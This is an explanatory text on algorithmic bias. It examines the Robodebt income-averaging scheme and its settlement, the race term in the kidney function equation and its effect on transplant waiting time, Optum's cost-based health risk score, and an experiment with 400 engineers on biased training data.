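In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved that settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of the earlier $112 million. Of the new sum, $475 million is for compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average compensation is $3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its $35 million. Many will receive a fixed payment of $1,750, or $1,000 if the government never collected more from them than they owed and they can show that the false debt harmed them. Others can ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone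 close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death.

AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government plans to pay before the end of 2026, although the court's estimate allowed until July 2028 for the individual claims. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting the payouts from tax and income tests (parliamentary tracker OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without it, compensation for false debts could have counted as income and reduced people's benefits.

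SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure probably includes the withdrawn debts, since $1.763 billion plus the two settlements comes to about $2.42 billion. If so, most of it is money the government had no right to claim, and more than half of those debts were never collected. Still, the settlements, legal work and years of correcting records added expense, and a measure meant to save $1.7 billion lost money.

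Holding individuals responsible was harder. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, an inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. A deputy commissioner took charge of the eventual investigation.

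In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that two officials, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from its own investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

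The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The Commission wanted departments to explain such systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and make the rules available to independent experts. These measures would probably have worked well against Robodebt, because a student with a summer job could have found the fault by reading a description of the rule. With many learned rules, experts need data to find the fault.

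### Whether the rule was biased

Robodebt did not use race, sex or age, and it divided everyone's income in the same way. One can therefore call it unreliable and unlawful without calling it biased. On this view, its fault was a false assumption about when people earned their money, and treating that fault as bias could lead to the wrong fix. For example, the department could have narrowed the gap between steady and irregular workers by inventing debts for steady workers too, without helping anyone. Most of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern legal advice, record-keeping and the treatment of recipients. Bias appears in them only once, in a proposal for a body to audit automated decisions.

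The rule was arguably biased because, among people who reported their income honestly, it would wrongly flag almost none of the steady earners but a great many of those with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He also found it completely inconsistent with social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. The rule held people on benefits to a standard based on a full-time employee with a constant wage.

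This second answer is more convincing. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the victims of bias need not share a race or sex. Recovering real overpayments did not justify a rule that predictably led to accusations against honest casual workers. Whether the scheme was also indirect discrimination in law depends partly on whether irregular work was more common in a legally protected group.

To find the flaw in Robodebt with a paired test, a tester would have had to keep a recipient's annual income at $26,000 and change the months in which the person earned it. Changing only the sex on the recipient's file would not have revealed the flaw.

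## The race term in the kidney function formula

From 1999 until the early 2020s, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. The formulas included a term for race, which researchers had added to try to make the estimates more accurate. But a higher result indicates healthier kidneys, so the term could delay when Black patients close to kidney failure began to accrue waiting time for a transplant.

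The formulas estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. A value below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease. Doctors can measure GFR directly by injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, but they usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. The formulas adjust for age and sex because older people and women tend to have less muscle, so the same creatinine level points to weaker kidneys in them.

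### How an average became a constant

A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published one of the most widely used formulas in 2009. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* sets out the full equation. For a patient whose creatinine is above a reference level, it starts with this calculation:

141 × (creatinine ÷ reference level)^−1.209 × 0.993^age

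The formula then multiplies the result by 1.018 if the patient is a woman and by 1.159 if the patient is Black. Creatinine is in milligrams per deciliter, and the reference level is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. For patients below that level, the exponent is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men instead of −1.209. The answer is in milliliters per minute for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square meters.

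The number 1.159 came from a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best reproduce a set of known results. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Researchers pooled ten studies that had directly measured the GFR of 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. They then fitted the logarithm of measured GFR to creatinine, age, sex and race. On a logarithmic scale, each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and converting back turns the additions into multiplications. Being Black added about 0.1476, and e^0.1476 is 1.159. Black participants therefore had a measured GFR about 16% higher, on average, than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine.

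The 95% confidence interval for the factor was narrow, from 1.144 to 1.170, but it describes the average, not how much individuals vary around it. The groups also differed in health. Prospective kidney donors, who have to be healthy, made up 17% of the non-Black participants and under 3% of the Black ones, while diabetes was more than three times as common among the non-Black participants. Part of the 16% may therefore reflect who the studies recruited.

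An older formula used an even larger factor, 1.210. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment dates from 1999 and rested on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. But the larger 2009 data set still contained a difference that the researchers could not explain by age or sex.

Laboratories then built the formula into their software. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* that reports typically listed two values, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. The equation began as a learned rule, since regression is among the simplest kinds of machine learning. Once in the software, it worked like a hand-written rule and applied an average across 2,601 people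 in full to every patient whom a clinic recorded as Black.

### One patient under three formulas

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 has four times the reference level for men. The 2021 equation, which the same group fitted without race, has slightly different constants.

| Formula | Constant | Creatinine | Age | Race | eGFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, recorded as Black | 141 | 4^−1.209 = 0.187 | 0.993^50 = 0.704 | 1.159 | 21.5 |
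| 2009, recorded as anything else | 141 | 0.187 | 0.704 | – | 18.6 |
| 2021 | 142 | 4^−1.200 = 0.189 | 0.9938^50 = 0.733 | – | 19.7 |

Under the policy quoted by Howell (2023) in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, an adult on the kidney transplant list in the United States starts to accumulate waiting time when GFR is 20 or lower or when dialysis begins, whichever comes first. With the same blood test result, the man qualifies under either formula without race but not when the race term is included.

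Dividing 20 by 1.159 gives 17.3, so the term in effect lowered the threshold for Black patients from 20 to 17.3. If the man's kidneys lose two points a year, he starts earning waiting time about 16 months later than a white man with the same test results. He would start earning it once on dialysis whatever the formula, so the most he could lose is the period between reaching 20 and starting dialysis. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so 16 months is a serious loss.

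### Accuracy of the old and new equations

An equation usually fits the data used to develop it better than new data, so Inker and colleagues tested theirs on a separate set of 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. They compared each person's estimated GFR with the measured GFR and reported the median error separately for Black and non-Black participants.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black / other) |
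|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The 2021 creatinine equation replaced a typical overestimate for Black participants with an underestimate of almost the same size, and it increased the typical error for everyone else from 0.5 to 3.9. The gap between the groups more than doubled. The equation does better on large errors, since the two groups now have about the same share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, but this is partly because the non-Black share fell by three percentage points.

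Some hospitals had dropped the race term before 2021 and kept the rest of the old equation. The researchers instead refitted the equation, which raised the estimates for both Black and non-Black patients by about 3.5 compared with only dropping the term. This split the error between the two groups instead of leaving it almost entirely on Black patients. Refitting could not close the gap between the groups, because any formula based only on creatinine, age and sex gives the same answer for two people with the same values. The split depends on the share of Black people in the data used for fitting, which was 31.5% here. A larger share would have made the equation fit Black patients better and everyone else worse.

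The main analysis supports the claim, which news reports usually state as fact, that the race term made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. But when Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation had a typical error of zero for Black participants and underestimated GFR for everyone else. The gap of 3.2 between the two groups remained. There is also very little evidence about the Black patients most relevant to transplant decisions, since only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

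A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nevertheless recommended that every American laboratory adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force spent ten months weighing the alternatives, including their consequences for care and how easily laboratories could introduce them. Four task force members, including Inker and Eneanya, also co-wrote the study. Adoption has been uneven, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation without the Black value, partly because Europe has fewer Black patients. In the American data, that version had the largest error for Black people.

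### Whether a more accurate rule can be unfair

The argument for the race term is that leaving out a characteristic that affects creatinine produces systematic errors for the people who have it. Underestimating a patient's kidney function can also harm her, because doctors may diagnose a disease she doesn't have or withhold drugs that are unsafe at a low GFR. Doctors decide whether to prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, partly on the basis of eGFR. The 2021 equation satisfies fairness through unawareness but still errs in opposite directions for the two groups.

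Opponents of the term answer that race is a social category and a poor proxy for physiology. A man with one Black parent would have an eGFR of either 21.5 or 18.6, depending on his recorded race. The size of the factor also depends on the population studied. Inker and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Flamant and colleagues that argued for a lower factor in African Europeans than in African Americans. This difference is hard to explain if the factor measures something about being Black.

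The new equation keeps sex and age, which are crude averages as well. But a birth date, unlike race, does not change from one country to another or with the person filling in the form. Sex may not be necessary either. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues tested a formula that uses neither race nor sex in Europe, the United States and Africa, and found it more accurate than commonly used ones.

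Average accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. For a patient near the transplant threshold, an estimate that is two points too high can keep them from accruing waiting time for a year, while one that is two points too low lets them start accruing it early. For a patient who needs metformin, the low estimate is the harmful one. A formula can therefore have the smallest average error and still do most of its harm to one group, if that group's errors fall on the harmful side of an important threshold.

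The transplant list is a queue, so one group's estimates matter relative to another's. The 3.2-point gap under the old equation therefore puts Black candidates at a disadvantage, whichever analysis is right. If the larger gap under the 2021 equation holds near a GFR of 20, it gives them an advantage over other candidates with the same measured GFR. Supporters of the new equation can point out that Black Americans are over three times more likely than white Americans to have kidney failure and less likely to get a transplant. That is a good reason to help Black patients, but it is an argument for compensation and doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

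Much of this dilemma comes from relying on creatinine alone. The kidneys also filter cystatin C, a protein whose level in the blood depends less on muscle. An equation that uses both substances and ignores race has a gap of 3.0, slightly smaller than that of the old creatinine equation with the race term. Adding race to the combined equation helps only a little, with a gap of 1.9 in the 2012 version. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled several studies, found an average error of 1.8 in both groups for equations of this type, although the figure for Black participants was imprecise.

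Including race made the creatinine formula fit better on average, but it was still unfair, at least after 2012. By then, international guidelines recommended measuring cystatin C to confirm a doubtful result, and the race term was a cheap substitute for that second blood test. In 2021, few laboratories ran the test routinely, and Inker and colleagues called for faster and less expensive ways to do it.

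### Restoring lost waiting time

Since July 27, 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, has banned formulas with a race term. The ban helped future patients but left people already on the list with the waiting-time start dates the old formula had given them. From January 5, 2023, the network required every kidney program to search its list within a year for Black candidates whom the term had delayed.

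To get the credit, a program must document that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, the network then backdates the waiting time to the date of that result. The 50-year-old man would qualify if someone found his old laboratory report, ideally one that listed both 21.5 and 18.6. The credit is somewhat generous, because a candidate with a qualifying result before joining the list normally earns time only from registration. Backdating assumes that the patient would have joined as soon as he could, which seems fair when the formula was one reason his doctor didn't refer him.

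Progress was slow at first. Howell counted 6,103 completed corrections by July 2023, but only 12 of 232 active programs had confirmed that they had finished. The fullest account is a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. According to HCPLive, 21,119 candidates received a total of 51,061 years of waiting time. The median was 1.7 years. The average was higher, at about 2.4 years, because a few people had lost much more time, in one case 21.2 years.

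### Effects of the correction

Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and then declined slowly. Other candidates' rate declined at the same pace, so there is no sign the benefit wore off. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the people with restored waiting time had received a kidney by June 2025. Some of them would have received one anyway.

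The transplant rate for other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, took this to suggest that the correction had not harmed them. There were about 2.2 other candidates for each Black one, so if every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for the others, their rate should have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. The study's confidence interval, from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, excludes a fall that large. Growth in the number of donated kidneys probably accounted for some of the extra transplants, since Howell's figures show total transplants rising by almost 10% in the year after July 2022. Individual candidates may still have waited longer than they would have without the policy.

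The effect of the ban on the race term alone is harder to determine. In its first year, the share of newly listed Black candidates who qualified through dialysis fell from 61% to 55%, and more qualified earlier, through a blood test. Deaths among Black candidates on the list fell from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years, but they fell in every other group too, and Howell warns against crediting the policy.

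Many Black candidates got no time back. John Schold's analysis, described by CU Anschutz, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the following year. Some of the others had never had an early test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had the test but could not prove it. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), 274 Black patients were eligible. By April 2024, 61 of them had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Of the remaining 213, 109 got time back and 104 did not, because their old laboratory records were missing. Hospitals had to search for the records, whereas Robodebt made recipients search for old payslips, but patients still lost the time if the hospital found nothing.

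Khazanchi suspects that some centers had more staff for the search. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains how the network tightened the rules in 2025. Programs must now write down which sources they will check and tell each candidate whether they found evidence. They also need a procedure for confirming race, because only candidates registered as Black can receive the credit. The changes took effect on September 10 (OPTN, 2025). They cover people who reach the transplant list, but HCPLive reports that getting onto the list remains the main difficulty, for Black patients and for others.

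## A health risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the 2010s, many American hospitals used commercial software to decide which patients should get extra care. One widely used program gave each patient a risk score without using race, unlike the kidney formula. Yet in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study in Science, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The gap arose because the developer had trained the program to predict how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated the score as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

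The software was Impact Pro, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). It came from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The extra care, called high-risk care management, gave patients dedicated nurses and additional appointments to keep chronic illnesses under control. Places were expensive and limited. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for this care. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

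### Why spending is a poor measure of illness

An illness adds to medical spending only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor recommends treatment, and the patient accepts it. Someone who can't take time off work or get to the clinic may never see a doctor. Someone who distrusts doctors may refuse treatment, and a doctor who takes a patient's pain less seriously may not recommend it. Less is then spent on these patients' care, even though they are still ill.

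In an invented example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients in group A but only $1,600 for patients in group B, who get less treatment. A rule predicts these costs perfectly and selects everyone expected to cost at least $8,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 4 | $8,000 | Yes |
| From group B | 4 | $6,400 | No |
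| From group B | 5 | $8,000 | Yes |

The first two patients are equally ill, but only the one from group A gets help. A patient from group B needs a fifth condition to qualify. More data or a better learning procedure would not fix this, because the predictions are already perfect.

A rule can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Impact Pro's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications, procedures and the previous year's costs. A patient who received little treatment for her illnesses last year will probably receive little next year, so a score that uses past costs reflects differences in treatment.

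### What one hospital's records revealed

A large academic hospital gave Obermeyer's team the risk scores, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' later bills and medical records. Outside researchers rarely get such access. The main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

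The score was nevertheless roughly calibrated by race for cost, though badly miscalibrated for illness. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score would therefore have passed a fairness check based on cost, the program's own target.

Both results could hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Poverty probably accounts for part of the spending gap, though perhaps not all of it. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black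 doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading, because the score appeared to favor Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. But Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, and a rule based on illness would have selected more of them than the score did.

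### The simulated rise from 17.7% to 46.5%

The study's best-known result, which came from a simulation, is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it. They swapped each pair in which the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

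The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but a better score would not necessarily produce the same result. The swaps relied on patients' recorded illnesses, whereas a real score has to forecast them. The swaps also moved only Black patients in and white patients out, although some white patients below the cutoff must have been sicker than their bills suggested.

Neither figure describes who joined the program, because doctors and administrative rules also affected enrollment. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth Group responded to the study by calling the score one of many elements in the choice, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

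At this hospital, that knowledge corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. By the study's test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

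### Changing the target

To test the remedy, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method, left out race and changed only what each model predicted. One model predicted avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, including their share of all patients' costs and illnesses.

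| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. These patients as a group also had more illness than those selected before, and they accounted for almost as much avoidable cost. The main drawback was that the new score predicted total costs less well.

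Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Care programs save money by preventing emergencies, but they increase spending on things like primary care. Predicting avoidable costs would also have led the hospital's program to admit more Black patients. There was a case for predicting total costs, since insurers already hold the data and the programs exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used products, including this one.

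After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured people across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a new target that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. If about 12% of these people were Black, as at the hospital, the excess fell from one extra condition for every nine Black patients to one for every 57.

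The 84% figure comes from stored data and is not a count of patients who received care. When the study came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the company and hoped a future version of the product would include the improvement.

### What the study could not establish

The study did not measure how missing a place in the program affected people. It followed the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, but some very ill people may gain little from another call from a nurse. The researchers also ran checks to rule out a large effect of the program on patients' health within the year, since such an effect would have distorted their comparison. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and his co-authors call the damage "unmeasured harm." Because the harm was not measured, nobody can translate the gap in scores into a number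 of avoidable hospital stays or deaths.

All the detailed results came from one hospital. The manufacturer's analysis makes it unlikely that the results were unique to that hospital, but the company ran that analysis itself and included only people with commercial insurance. The study's main comparison also left out other ethnic groups and differences within each group, such as those between Black women and Black men.

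Counting chronic conditions can also underestimate illness, because patients who don't see a doctor go undiagnosed. If this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap in illness was larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes this problem using diabetes as an example and concludes that there is rarely a perfect solution.

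*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organizations that use such software, describes how one health organization found a way to reduce the problem. The usual approach treats people with no blood sugar test on record as if their blood sugar were low. The organization instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, used it to estimate the risk for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of color and people in poorer neighborhoods.

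### Tests on other data and in other systems

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found independent evidence of the spending problem in a national survey of Americans from 2015 and 2016. Among the people with the highest medical spending, Black people had slightly higher costs than white people but were considerably sicker.

Milliman, a consulting firm and rival vendor, got a different result when it tested two of its own cost-predicting scores (Rode and Leida, 2020, *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*). The study used Medicare records for 135,247 Black people and an equal number of white people of similar ages. In the top 3% by one score, Black people had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and white people 21.7.

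Rode and Leida credit the design of their scores, which ignore past spending and make limited use of procedure codes, but their data suggest another explanation. The two groups had almost the same number of conditions, 9.4 and 9.3, but care for the Black group cost 7% more, so there was no shortfall in spending for the scores to reproduce. The condition counts also missed any illness that no doctor had recorded, because they came from insurance claims.

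Leaving out past spending could still be a good idea. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper that revisited the Optum case, argues that adding inputs can make a rule worse when its target is a biased proxy. Past spending may help a model predict cost partly by identifying people who get care easily, which doesn't help it find people who need care.

Much of the later research reuses the original evidence. Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer's team from publishing the patients' records, so they released an artificial data set modeled on them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) and *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) both used the study's data to test methods for distributing care. Such work can improve the remedy, but it can't confirm the original finding because it depends on data from the same hospital. *Detecting,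 Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three targets on a health claims data set and found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased target.

The same mistake can occur in a hand-written rule. Nearly every American emergency department ranks arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Doctors at one large medical center worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to list the critical conditions that triage must not miss. The index caught those conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The playbook also warns about software that predicts missed appointments. Clinics want to know who will choose not to come, but the software counts every absence, including those caused by a lack of transport.

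### The response from the company and regulators

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." This was true, but it did not explain why hospitals were using a cost forecast to find the sickest patients. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the tool or the hospital's use of it was at fault. Both contributed, since Optum chose cost as the target and the hospital chose to automatically identify patients with high scores for the program.

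That December, two senators wrote to two federal agencies and five large insurers, including UnitedHealth, to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* reported. In a statement supporting the new kidney equation, UnitedHealth Group (2021) described a working group that reviewed clinical algorithms for bias. The company also warned about calculators that use race, although Impact Pro had produced its disparity without using race.

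Federal rules became more specific in 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) barred health care providers and other organizations covered by the Affordable Care Act's discrimination rules from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools." The term includes risk prediction tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the voided provisions, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

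## Biased programmers or biased data: an experiment with 400 engineers

When a learned rule turns out to be biased, people tend to blame either the data or the programmers. Both explanations are plausible for the health risk score, because the spending records reflected unequal care and someone at Optum chose to predict spending. In 2019, researchers at Columbia University tried to separate the two causes by having about 400 engineers write programs for the same task, some with biased data and some without. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) report in *Biased Programmers?* that biased predictions came mostly from biased data.

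### The task and the four groups

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the biographical details on a job application. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had collected the scores in a skills survey of a representative sample of adults. The engineers trained their programs on a sample from the survey, then used them to predict the scores of 20,000 other people. This gave the researchers 8.2 million predictions to compare with the actual scores.

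Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large university and did the task as graded homework. Almost a third of these students had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The other 60 participants were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received representative data. The other three received a "dataset of convenience," as Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call it in the study's public registration. It contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at math, so it was biased against women. One of these groups also received a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. Another received the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within each group, the researchers also varied the incentives. Some students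 needed higher accuracy to pass, and some could earn more extra credit.

### How a bad sample produces a biased rule

As an illustration, suppose 400 women take the test. Half of them score 300 and half score 240, so their average is 270. A data set of convenience includes all 200 low scorers but only 50 of the high scorers. The average for women in the data is then:

(200 × 240 + 50 × 300) / 250 = 252

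If the data represents men properly, a program that fits it well will underestimate women's scores by 18 points on average, even though every score in the data is correct. The error arises because the missing women are mostly high scorers. The small number of women does not cause it, since 250 typical women would still average 270.

An engineer could easily overlook this. Engineers usually check a program by holding back part of the data and seeing how well the program predicts it, but the high-scoring women are missing from that part too. The program would do well on this check, just as St George's program did when the school compared it with the selectors it imitated. The Columbia researchers avoided this problem by testing every program on a representative sample.

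One way to correct the data is to give more weight to the kind of people it has too few of. Counting each high-scoring woman four times restores the average to 270. But the engineer has to know which people are underrepresented, because counting every woman four times leaves the average at 252.

The researchers also ran a paired test on gender, but the comparison with actual scores was more informative. A program can pass the paired test and still underestimate women through other details, such as part-time work, or fail it and still be accurate if men and women with the same biography score differently.

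### What the data and the engineers contributed

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Baseline |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Biased | Reminder | More accurate, but mostly not through less bias |
| Biased | Reminder and technical paper | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

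The published summary gives a figure for only one of these effects. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' extra effort. Those with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work improves a program more when the data is good, so engineers have more reason to work longer. For example, if better data reduced the underestimate for women from 18 points to six, eight points of that 12-point reduction would come from the data itself and four from the additional work.

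The one-third estimate is less certain than the finding that better data reduced bias. The researchers randomly assigned the data and the incentives, but the engineers decided how long to work, so separating the effect of their effort requires further assumptions.

Klein (2020) writes in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on a talk by Bo Cowgill, that both biased programmers and biased data affected the outcomes. The phrase "biased programmers" is misleading, because the reason given is that data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. An engineer who gives up early on a bad data set may leave more bias in the program without being prejudiced against anyone. A company that pays bonuses for accuracy will therefore get less for its money if it supplies poor data.

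### Reminders and technical guidance

The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the variance of their errors rather than their bias. In this statistical sense, bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. They combine in a standard measure of accuracy:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

Suppose the programs underestimate women by 18 points on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 18² + 20² = 724. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and halves the standard deviation, the mean squared error falls by 41%, to 18² + 10² = 424, but the programs still underestimate women by 18 points on average.

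The distinction matters because the same research group has described the reminder more favorably elsewhere. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) cites the experiment as showing that reminders are among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. The experiment gives little support for the idea that a reminder would close the gap between men and women, though an employer who reads that description might expect it to.

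Technical guidance had mixed results. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their group as a whole produced worse programs than the group given only the reminder. The researchers had written in their registration that engineers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques. Those who understood the paper may also have been better engineers to begin with, so the experiment can't show that teaching the others would have had the same effect.

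*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) tested more specific feedback on people's own judgments in an experiment with 99 participants. The researchers told some participants, for example, that they had predicted a high income for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people, and that their decisions would be fairer if the two figures were closer. Such feedback shows people a specific gap in their predictions, but it uses equal selection rates as the standard, so it can push them toward less accurate predictions if the groups' actual incomes differ.

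### Whether the engineers' backgrounds mattered

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who showed less bias on a psychological test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. The study provides little evidence about Black or Latino engineers, because they made up only about 5% of the sample, which is roughly 20 people, or five in each of the four groups.

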